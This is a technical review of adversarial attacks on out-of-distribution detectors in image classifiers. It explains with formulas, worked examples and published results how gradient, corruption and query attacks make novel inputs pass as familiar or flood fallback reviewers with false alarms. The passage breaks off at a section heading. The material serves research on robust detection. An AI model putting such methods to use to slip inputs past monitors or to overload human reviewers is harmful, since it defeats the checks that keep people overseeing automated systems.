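# Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors: slipping past the detector and setting it off on purpose

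## How an out-of-distribution detector starts a fallback, and two ways to attack it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Developers add one because a model produces an output for every input, even kinds of input that never appeared in training, and often does so with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

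An input is familiar (in-distribution) if it is of a kind that appeared in training, and novel (out-of-distribution) otherwise. When the detector flags an input as novel, the system sets the model's output aside and starts a fallback: it passes the input to a human reviewer, switches to a backup system, gives no answer, or brings a machine to a safe stop. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike those in its training data.

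An attacker who can alter inputs can exploit this arrangement in two ways. In an evasion attack, they alter a novel input so that the detector classifies it as familiar, and the model then acts on something it never learned to handle. In a triggering attack, they alter a familiar input so that the detector flags it and starts the fallback needlessly.

### Score and threshold

Most detectors reduce the decision to one number. A score function S takes an input x and returns S(x), with high values for familiar inputs. The detector compares the score with a threshold τ:

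- if S(x) ≥ τ, the detector accepts x and the model's output goes through;
- if S(x) < τ, the detector flags x and the fallback starts.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use this rule and note that a flagged input may trigger a warning or require human intervention. Some researchers reverse the scale so that a high score means the input is novel, but here a high score always means it is familiar.

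Developers usually choose τ from familiar data alone, since they cannot collect in advance the novel inputs that a system will receive. They often set it to accept 95% of familiar inputs, a choice that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) describe as typical in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. At that threshold, a system that receives 10,000 familiar inputs a day will send about 500 of them to the fallback even without an attacker. Whoever staffs the fallback has to plan for that load, and a triggering attack adds to it.

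### Four families of score

The common scores are all computed from values inside an ordinary classifier. For an input x and K possible classes, the network computes K raw numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one: pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). The layer before the logits produces the feature vector z, a longer list of numbers that describes the input.

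- **Largest softmax probability:** S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, having found that the top probability tends to be lower for novel inputs than for familiar ones, even though it is a poor measure of confidence taken alone.
- **Energy:** S(x) = T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy as the negative of this quantity, so that low energy means familiar.
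- **Mahalanobis distance:** S(x) = −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ), where μₖ is the average feature vector of class k in the training data and C is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is high when z lies close to the centre of some class, with distance measured relative to the spread of the data. Detectors of this type go back to Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.
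- **Nearest neighbours:** S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest feature vector in the training set, after scaling all vectors to length one. Here k counts neighbours, and Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for their smaller benchmark. They dropped the Mahalanobis method's assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, because a statistical test on their network's features rejected it.

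At T = 1, the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy-based score. Both terms tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes some of the difference between familiar and novel inputs that a detector needs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and a novel image of a house number had nearly the same softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy-based scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

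Selective prediction also uses a score and a threshold, with the model answering only when its confidence is high enough. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, define two measures for it. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. In one of their examples, an image classifier is wrong about 5% of the time when it answers everything and about 0.5% of the time when it answers only the 80% of images on which it is most confident. Selective prediction is meant to withhold wrong answers on both familiar and novel inputs, whereas an OOD detector is meant to catch novel inputs. The two tasks overlap enough that Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability for both. In terms of selective prediction, a triggering attack lowers coverage and an evasion attack raises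 selective risk.

### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

Researchers compare detectors mainly by two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, novel inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% true positives. It measures the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better.

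AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently even without an attack. Sun and colleagues compared the four scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and averaged the results over five sets of novel images. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest AUROC of the four, 0.865, against 0.909 for the largest softmax probability. But the Mahalanobis detector did better than the softmax detector on FPR95, accepting 37.9% of novel images against 57.7%. Nearest neighbours did best on both measures but still accepted 29.2% of the unaltered novel images.

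The two numbers are also limited as measures of triggering attacks, because both depend on a whole set of scores and neither depends on the threshold that a deployed system uses. Suppose a detector gives 20 familiar images the scores 41, 61, 62 and so on up to 79, and gives ten novel images the scores 11 to 20. Before deployment, the developers fix the threshold at 60, which accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images. One attack lowers the scores of all the familiar images by 20 points. Another works on only two of the 19 accepted images, but lowers their scores to 4 and 5.

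| | AUROC | FPR95 | Familiar images flagged at the fixed threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 0% | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| All familiar scores fall by 20 | 1.00 | 0% | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Two familiar scores fall to 4 and 5 | 0.90 | 100% | 3 of 20 (15%) |

In the first attack, every familiar image sets off the fallback, but both metrics remain perfect because the lowest familiar score (21) is still above the highest novel score (20). In the second attack, FPR95 rises to its worst possible value, while the false-alarm rate rises only to 15%. This happens because FPR95 is measured at a threshold chosen during evaluation, whereas a deployed detector with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust it. To accept 19 of the 20 attacked familiar images, the evaluation has to lower the threshold to 5, which lets all ten novel images pass.

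FPR95 is more informative about evasion. If attackers alter only the novel inputs, clean familiar inputs still determine the threshold, and FPR95 estimates the share of attacked novel inputs that would get past a detector set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For triggering attacks, operators need to know the share of attacked familiar inputs that fall below the existing threshold.

### The two attacks as optimisation problems

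Write δ for the change that the attacker makes to an input, so that the detector receives x + δ. The attacker has a perturbation budget ε, the most by which any single input value may change. For a colour image the input values are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, which a standard file stores in steps from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to move by at most 8 steps. The two attacks are:

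- **Evasion**, for a novel x: choose δ to maximise S(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i. The attack succeeds if S(x + δ) ≥ τ.
- **Triggering**, for a familiar x: choose δ to minimise S(x + δ) under the same limit. The attack succeeds if S(x + δ) < τ.

The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the input keep its meaning. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat, so a correct detector should treat it like the original. How large the budget can be is a matter of judgement. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier work for testing with budgets as small as 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and argued that a change of 8/255 does not visibly alter what the images show. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020)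 had already found that small changes to either kind of input could fool the leading detectors of the time.

The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack on classifiers. Turned against a detector's score, one step of an evasion attack is

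xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ)) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps. The gradient ∇S(xₜ) contains one number for each input value, and the sign of each number shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the score. The attacker moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the score. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from its original back within that limit. A triggering attack replaces the plus sign with a minus sign and is otherwise the same.

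Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and α is 2. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Other pixel values may rise and then fall as the gradient changes. All the values change at once, and the attacker computes a new gradient after every step. Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps in each direction when they tested detectors.

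To mislead a classifier, an attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, but to mislead a detector, the attacker should follow the gradient of S. Azizmalayeri and colleagues pointed out that some authors had tested their detectors only with attacks on the classifier. These attacks were weak against the detector and made the defences look stronger than they were.

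PGD can find inputs that fool a detector, but failing to find any does not prove that the detector is safe. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, and it reached very similar loss values each time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, but acknowledged that the search might have missed isolated, more damaging changes. They also tested only a classifier's loss, and the score of an OOD detector may have a different landscape.

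### Why small changes add up

A linear score shows how changes that are too small to notice can move a detector's output a long way. Let S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with a fixed weight wᵢ for each input value. Changing the input by δ changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker sets δᵢ = ε wherever the weight is positive and δᵢ = −ε wherever it is negative. Every product is then positive, and the total shift is

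ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so it has 3,072 input values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, an attacker can raise the score by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, and can lower it by the same amount by reversing all the signs. If we ignore values already at the edge of the brightness range, the attacker can therefore make any novel input that scores less than 0.96 below the threshold pass as familiar, and can make any familiar input that scores less than 0.96 above it set off the fallback.

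Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because if each value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the shift from a deliberate attack. A detector may therefore work well with noisy cameras and still be easy to attack.

This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who made it about classifiers. They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around each input, but that claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)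 reports that an image and its attacked version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that networks are more non-linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The linear case therefore explains how thousands of small changes can combine, but it poorly predicts the exact shift that a given deep detector allows. PGD does not need the network to be linear, because it takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

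### The attacker's goals, knowledge and access

The evasion attacker wants the system to act on an input that should go to the fallback. Karunanayake and colleagues mention new forms of financial fraud and previously unseen malware as cases where novelty is the warning sign. The triggering attacker wants the fallback to run in order to overload reviewers with ordinary cases, slow a service down, or make a vehicle or machine stop.

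In some settings, an attacker who wants to trigger the detector can simply send nonsense, which a working detector would flag correctly. Altering a familiar input has two advantages over this. The altered input looks ordinary, so the operator cannot easily filter it out or recognise the attack. This method also suits an attacker who can only tamper slightly with inputs that other people supply.

Galil and El-Yaniv describe a related attacker who combines the two directions. In their example, a lender uses a model to approve loans and relies on the model's confidence to decide which predictions to trust. The attacker raises the model's confidence in its wrong predictions and lowers it in the right ones without changing any predicted label, so an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual.

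How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the exact gradient of the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries, or computes the change to the input on substitute models and hopes it also works on the target. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker sees only the predicted labels and computes gradients on a group of other networks. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence under test, for example by following the gradient of that defence's own score. Tests that combine full knowledge with an adaptive attack come closest to the worst case, but they may overstate what an ordinary outsider can do against a system that keeps its model private.

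The budget ε describes an attacker who can edit the digital input directly, for instance by uploading a file. It poorly describes an attacker who can only place an object in front of a camera, because that person does not control individual pixel values. Mądry and colleagues treated the set of allowed changes as part of the definition of an attack, and left better measures of visual similarity to later research.

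In all these cases the attacker is an outsider who changes the inputs but not the model. Operators can also misuse abstention, for example by building a model that declines to answer for people they would rather not serve. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that manipulating uncertainty signals can hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high, and proposes auditing the model's confidence and requiring proof that the system ran the model as claimed. Such audits can expose a model whose confidence the operator has manipulated, but they do not stop an outsider from altering inputs.

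### Novel inputs and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Detecting adversarial examples and detecting novel inputs are separate tasks, although some methods are designed for both. Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score for both, while Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to separate work. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish between the aim of building a detector that still sorts familiar from novel inputs when an attacker targets it and the aim of finding a single method that handles both novel inputs and attacks on the classifier.

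These aims can call for opposite decisions about the same image. Under the first aim, the detector should accept a familiar image with a small alteration, because the image is still familiar. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, instead tested how well detectors flag images that an attacker had altered to mislead the classifier. They describe these attacks as non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker did not target the detector, so a high AUROC in such a test is not evidence that the detector would withstand an attack on its own score.

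A detector of adversarial examples can help against evasion, since an altered novel input belongs in the fallback whatever the reason for flagging it. But it can make triggering attacks worse if the system sends every altered image to the same fallback, because flagging the attacker's image then starts the fallback, as the attacker intended.

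## Experiments that make novel inputs pass as familiar

Researchers have tested evasion attacks on OOD detectors since about 2019, almost always on photographs and usually assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Under those conditions, standard detectors accept most altered novel images as familiar, often after changes too small to notice. Researchers have done far less work on attackers who don't have the model.

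### Early attacks on low-confidence detectors

Before 2019, research on adversarial examples mostly started from familiar images, and research on OOD detection mostly ignored attackers. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) combined the two by altering novel images and checking whether detectors still flagged them.

Sehwag and colleagues mainly targeted ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score. ODIN divides the logits by a high temperature, here 1,000, before applying the softmax. It also shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, because familiar images tend to gain more from this than novel ones. Sehwag and colleagues took a published ODIN detector for CIFAR-10, set to accept 95% of familiar images, and ran 100 steps of PGD on novel images. The attack picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random and changed the image until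 the classifier assigned it that class with high confidence, without using ODIN's score as a guide.

ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered novel images from every source. With a budget of 8/255, it missed 68.8% of altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 81.6% of altered photographs from the internet. At 16/255, it missed 97.4% and 98.7%. Only 4.2% of altered random noise images got through at the larger budget, but nearly all of them did on a network with a different architecture.

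ODIN failed because it relies on the classifier having low confidence on novel images. This is often the case when the images are unaltered, but ordinary training doesn't ensure it. In one set of examples, the classifier's average confidence was 0.99 on familiar images, 0.53 on unaltered novel images and 1.00 on altered novel images. An attacker who forces a confident answer therefore also gets past the detector.

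The high temperature does not prevent this. When the logits are small compared with T, ODIN's score before the nudge is approximately

S(x) ≈ (1/K) · [1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T],

where f_max is the largest of the K logits and f_mean is their average. The score rises with the gap between them, and making the classifier confident in one class widens that gap.

A second detector was harder to fool. Its developers had trained the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on synthetic novel images. The detector missed at most 47.5% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255, and its miss rate stayed well below 100% even with no limit on the budget. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the model's gradients gave PGD too little information. If so, a different search method might raise the miss rate above 47.5%.

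Adversarial training on familiar images gave limited protection against altered novel ones. After a classifier was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, attacks at 8/255 produced the attacker's chosen class 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 images and 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise.

### Following the detector's own score

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen and colleagues wrote attacks aimed at the detector itself. Their evasion attack on softmax scores is PGD from a random starting point within the budget, with each step chosen to lower the entropy of the class probabilities,

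H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With ten classes, it is about 2.30 when all are equally likely and 0 when one class has probability 1. Lowering entropy pushes the classifier towards a confident answer without requiring the attacker to choose the class in advance.

Their attack on the Mahalanobis detector targets a version that combines scores from several layers of the network:

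p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σₗ αₗMₗ(x) + b))).

Here Mₗ(x) is the Mahalanobis score at layer l, and the weights αₗ and the constant b come from a small model trained to separate familiar from novel inputs. A value of p near 1 means the detector judges the input familiar. For a novel image, the attacker follows the gradient that increases −log(1 − p), which raises p.

A ten-step attack with a perturbation limit of 1/255 cut the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.916 to 0.103 for the softmax score and from 0.885 to 0.325 for the Mahalanobis score. These drops are larger than evasion alone would produce, because the attack also altered the familiar images to lower their scores.

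*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, mainly proposes a training method, but it also tests evasion alone. The attack altered only the novel images, using 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. Against softmax and ODIN, it maximised −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ. In terms of the logits fₖ, this equals log Σₖ exp(fₖ) − f_mean, which is close to the top logit minus the average logit. ODIN's score depends on almost the same quantity, which probably explains why its AUROC fell to 0.002.

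### An attack that needs only ordinary image corruptions

*ATOM* also includes an attack that uses no gradients. The attacker makes 75 copies of a novel image by applying 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. They run all 75 through the detector and keep the copy that scores as most familiar. This requires the detector's outputs but no knowledge of the model.

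The table gives the FPR95 (the share of novel images accepted) on CIFAR-10, with AUROC in brackets. The results are averages over six collections of novel images.

| Detector | Unaltered | Best of 75 corrupted copies | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 50.5% (0.918) | 100.0% (0.584) | 100.0% (0.138) |
| ODIN | 21.7% (0.947) | 99.4% (0.514) | 100.0% (0.002) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.0% (0.903) | 91.9% (0.439) | 95.1% (0.125) |

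The corruption attack was almost as successful as PGD at getting images accepted, even though it left AUROC much higher. The detector accepts any image that scores above the lowest 5% of familiar images. AUROC gets close to zero only when altered images outscore nearly all familiar ones, which takes a more precise attack.

The number of attempts also matters. If each corrupted copy had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, at least one of the 75 would pass about 98% of the time. The real chance is lower because copies of the same image are not independent, but a detector that handles a single corrupted image well may still fail against 75. The attacker does not need to see the scores. If the system reveals only whether it accepted an input, they can submit all 75 copies and succeed if any of them passes. However, the detector may flag dozens of near-identical images first, which an operator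 could notice.

Corruptions can change an image far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. But the detector should still flag a blurred or foggy photograph of a house number, because the image is novel to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *ATOM* also combined the two attacks by corrupting the image and then running PGD. The Mahalanobis detector, which had done best against each attack separately, accepted 99.9% of the resulting images as familiar.

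Other changes outside the pixel budget also fool detectors. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested ten strong detectors on several kinds of worst-case novel images, and each detector did notably worse on more than one kind. Some tended to accept images of a particular colour. Three detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes were still vulnerable to affine changes, which include rotation and scaling.

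### Larger pre-trained models

Large models trained on millions of images are much better at telling unaltered novel images from familiar ones. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether they are also harder to attack. He used a Vision Transformer, a large image model, adapted to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The novel images came from CIFAR-10, whose images look similar but belong to different classes. Without an attack, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.980, above a human benchmark of about 0.96.

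Better detection of ordinary novel images did not make the detectors resistant to attack. Fort then altered 128 of the novel images in 30 small steps along the gradient of the score. When the largest change to any input value reached 1/255, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score had dropped to 0.413. The AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.943 to 0.275.

The relative Mahalanobis score was less fragile than the ordinary one. It subtracts from each class distance the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The two distances largely cancel in directions where the classes do not differ, so an attacker gains little by moving the features in those directions. The attack lowered its AUROC from 0.971 to 0.718. Averaging the score over two networks brought the attacked AUROC to 0.786, compared with about 0.69 for each network alone. The advantage over the ordinary score shrank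 on an easier task, where the novel images were photographs of house numbers. There, the relative score's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.432, not far above the ordinary score's 0.345.

Image size had a larger effect. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, but this Vision Transformer takes images of 384 × 384, so the system enlarges them first. Fort's main attack altered the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many values. When he altered the small original instead, with the same limit on the change to each value, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 0.931. This is consistent with small changes adding up over many input values. It also means that an attacker who can upload only a small image has much less room to work with than one who can supply a large image.

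### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images paired with captions. The best-known example, CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text, and places matching images and texts close together in a shared feature space. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a developer writes a short text for each familiar class, such as "This is a dog", and computes a score from the image and these texts. The developer needs no training images for the task, only a list of class names.

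Fort also attacked a CLIP detector that scored each image by its highest similarity to any familiar class name minus its highest similarity to any novel class name. On the same CIFAR task, its AUROC fell from 0.947 without an attack to below 0.10 at 1/255, the worst result of any method he tested. The form of the score may be part of the reason, since the attacker can move the image towards a familiar word and away from the novel words at the same time. The texts stay fixed, so the attacker only needs a gradient through the image encoder. If an operator builds the detector from a model with public weights and predictable class names, an outsider may be able to reconstruct most of it.

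The 2022 figure comes from testing one score on one pair of small image collections. Newer vision-language detectors calculate their scores differently, so the figure is a reason to test them but does not predict their failure rates. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) is about detecting altered images. A good result on that task would not show how often an altered novel image passes as familiar, especially if the attacker knows about the checks for both alteration and novelty.

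### Why feature distances fail as well

Distance-based scores do not depend on the classifier's confidence, so they might seem to avoid the weakness in softmax and ODIN. But the feature vector z is also computed from the input, and an attacker can follow the gradient through it. For the Mahalanobis score with nearest class average μ, the gradient is

∇S(x) = −2 Jᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ),

where the matrix J describes how each feature responds to each input value. A step along this gradient moves the features towards the centre of the class, with extra weight on directions in which familiar images vary little.

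Suppose there is only one feature, and a class has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The detector accepts anything within three standard deviations, or a squared distance of 9. A novel image with a feature value of 2.5 has a squared distance of (2.5/0.5)² = 25, so the detector flags it. If the attacker can shift the feature to 1.4 without changing what the image shows, the squared distance falls to 7.84 and the image passes. The detector works on ordinary images because their features tend to reflect their content, but ordinary training does not guarantee this for an image found by searching for a mismatch between the two.

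The same reasoning applies to nearest-neighbour scores, where the attacker moves the input's features closer to those of stored training examples. It does not establish how large a perturbation the attack needs, which depends on how strongly the network's features respond to small pixel changes.

One large comparison seems to contradict this. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. On ImageNet, with PGD at 4/255, the AUROC was 0.9995 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.952 for the relative version, 0.557 for nearest neighbours and 0.041 for the softmax score.

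Lorenz and colleagues instead began with familiar images, altered them to mislead the classifier, and checked whether the detectors flagged the results. The attack did not target the Mahalanobis score. When they switched to DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, the same detector's AUROC was 0.492, no better than guessing. The near-perfect result therefore shows that one attack on the classifier leaves a clear trace in the features. Fort's attack on the score itself shows what can happen when the attacker accounts for that trace.

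Researchers also disagree about what counts as failure in such a test. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that these detectors are not ready for real-world use while they miss adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues did not treat such misses as faults, because they classed slightly altered familiar images as familiar. Tests that start with novel images and attack the detector's score provide more relevant evidence about evasion by novel inputs.

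### The 2026 tests

Stoica and colleagues ran such tests in 2026 as a baseline for their own smoothing defence. They used two sets of familiar images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with a ResNet-18 classifier, a fairly small network by current standards. For each set, they took novel images from six other collections. Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR set were close to the familiar data, while the collections of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes were more distant. They averaged the results over three separately trained classifiers.

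The attacker had full access to the model and ran 40 steps of PGD along the gradient of the underlying score, with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The team tested score-raising and score-lowering attacks separately, so the score-raising results measure evasion alone. Besides the softmax score, energy and ODIN, they tested GEN, a score based on generalised entropy, and fDBD, which estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

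The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under score-raising attack, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.578 (92.6%) | 0.251 (99.3%) | 0.038 (99.99%) |
| Energy | 0.552 (93.8%) | 0.229 (99.3%) | 0.032 (99.99%) |
| GEN | 0.569 (93.1%) | 0.241 (99.3%) | 0.035 (99.99%) |
| ODIN | 0.526 (93.2%) | 0.259 (98.8%) | 0.056 (99.98%) |
| fDBD | 0.695 (79.0%) | 0.435 (96.0%) | 0.179 (99.6%) |

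At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the softmax score's AUROC fell to 3.76%, but the detectors had already stopped being useful at much smaller budgets. At 2/255, four of the five accepted more than 92% of the altered images, even though their AUROC was still slightly above chance. Using fDBD, which looks at features, helped at the smallest budget but made almost no practical difference at the largest.

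The results on CIFAR-100 were similar. At 8/255, AUROC ranged from 0.052 to 0.110, and with each of the five scores the detector accepted at least 99.7% of the altered images. The acceptance rates at 2/255, between 84% and 92%, are harder to interpret because detectors for CIFAR-100 are weak even without an attack. The softmax detector in *ATOM* accepted 78% of novel images with no attack. The attack tables of Stoica and colleagues start at 2/255, so they do not show the acceptance rates without an attack.

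The team also tested PRO, a method that makes small changes to each input to lower its score before classifying it, because a novel input should lose more confidence than a familiar one. Applied to GEN on CIFAR-10, PRO raised the attacked AUROC from 0.569 to 0.730 at 2/255, but only from 0.035 to 0.105 at 8/255, where it still accepted 99.8% of the altered images. The attack followed the gradient of the underlying score. An adaptive attacker who also accounted for PRO's changes might do better, so even the modest gain at 2/255 is uncertain.

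### What an attacker without the model can do

White-box tests check whether a gradient search can find small changes to a novel image that make the detector accept it as familiar. For standard image detectors, it usually can. An attacker without the detector's weights has to find such changes another way, and white-box success rates do not measure how often that would work.

An attacker can estimate the gradient from queries. Sehwag and colleagues did this against Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which returned a confidence for each of five categories: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and random noise, all rated safe by the service. By making small changes and comparing the returned confidences, they got the service to assign all 30 images to each of the other four categories. The attack took about 3,000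 queries on average, and the mean confidence in the false category was 0.7. They pointed out that someone could use many fake accounts to flood human moderators with such images.

They also attacked a traffic-sign classifier with printed logos and made-up signs. While designing the images, they simulated random lighting, viewing angles and sizes so that the attack would still work after the images were printed and photographed. The classifier identified the made-up signs as the attacker's chosen traffic sign 95.2% of the time. For these signs, the attack could change the pixels inside the sign's outline by any amount.

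The two experiments show that an attacker can sometimes work through a public interface or a camera, but they targeted classifiers and did not measure whether an OOD detector would have stopped the images. A system that returns only "accepted" or "flagged" would give a query attacker much less information than Clarifai's confidences did, and a limit on queries would make 3,000 attempts per image harder to make. Neither measure does much against the corruption attack in *ATOM*, which needs at most 75 attempts and no confidences.

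An attacker can also transfer attacks from a substitute model. Lorenz and colleagues left these to future work, along with black-box attacks, which they considered more realistic. Stoica and colleagues tried black-box attacks on their own defence but reported none on the undefended scores, so the near-total acceptance rates in their table apply to an attacker who has the exact model.

White-box tests can also understate the danger. An evasion attacker may not care whether the changes are visible, particularly if no human looks at accepted inputs. Sehwag and colleagues noted that attacks starting from random noise could drop the limit on changes altogether and would then succeed more often. Many attackers do need to preserve something, such as the working code in a malicious file or the message in a banned image. But a limit of 8/255 per pixel does not describe what such an attacker can change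 in a file, a bank transaction or network traffic, so the success rates for small photographs cannot be assumed to apply to those systems.

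## Experiments that make ordinary inputs set off the fallback

Few researchers have tested triggering attacks on OOD detectors, but several have run similar experiments on related systems, such as models that decline to answer when unsure and systems that pass difficult cases to experts. Small changes to the input usually did serious damage, though few of the experiments measured how many extra cases a reviewer would receive.

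### Lowering a detector's score

In their 2026 score-lowering tests, Stoica and colleagues altered only the familiar images, not the novel ones. The table shows the AUROC of the undefended scores at 8/255 alongside the score-raising results.

| Score | CIFAR-10, lowering | CIFAR-10, raising | CIFAR-100, lowering | CIFAR-100, raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
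| Energy | 0.208 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| GEN | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| ODIN | 0.248 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.109 |
| fDBD | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

All five detectors did worse than chance under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, setting off the detector was harder than evading it. For the first four scores, it took roughly twice the budget, since lowering the score at 8/255 did about as much damage as raising it at 4/255. Evasion was no longer easier on CIFAR-100, where energy, GEN and ODIN had a lower AUROC under the score-lowering attack than under the score-raising one.

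The softmax score may resist the attack a little better than energy at this budget because it has a floor. As an attacker lowers the top probability, the image usually moves towards the boundary with a second class, where each class has a probability of about 0.5. If the attacker pushes further in the same direction, the second class becomes the most likely and the score rises again. To get the score much lower, the attacker has to make three or more classes about equally likely. The energy score has no such floor. Stoica and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. On CIFAR-10, softmax had a higher AUROC than energy only at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, its lead grew from less than 0.01 at 2/255 to about 0.16 at 8/255.

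AUROC does not tell an operator how many familiar images would set off the fallback, but it does give a minimum. Let p be the share of attacked familiar images that still score above the threshold, and q the share of unaltered novel images that do. An accepted familiar image always outscores a flagged novel one, so AUROC is at least p(1 − q), and therefore

p ≤ AUROC / (1 − q).

The softmax detector that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 accepted about half of the unaltered novel images. If q is 0.5 here too, an AUROC of 0.279 means the detector flags at least 44% of the attacked familiar images, compared with the usual 5%. The energy detector on CIFAR-100 flags at least 89%, even if q is as high as 0.8.

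PRO lowers each input's score before classifying it as in- or out-of-distribution. Applied to GEN at 8/255, it raised the AUROC under score-lowering attack from 0.260 to 0.560 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 0.037 on CIFAR-100.

### Reversing a model's confidence without changing its answers

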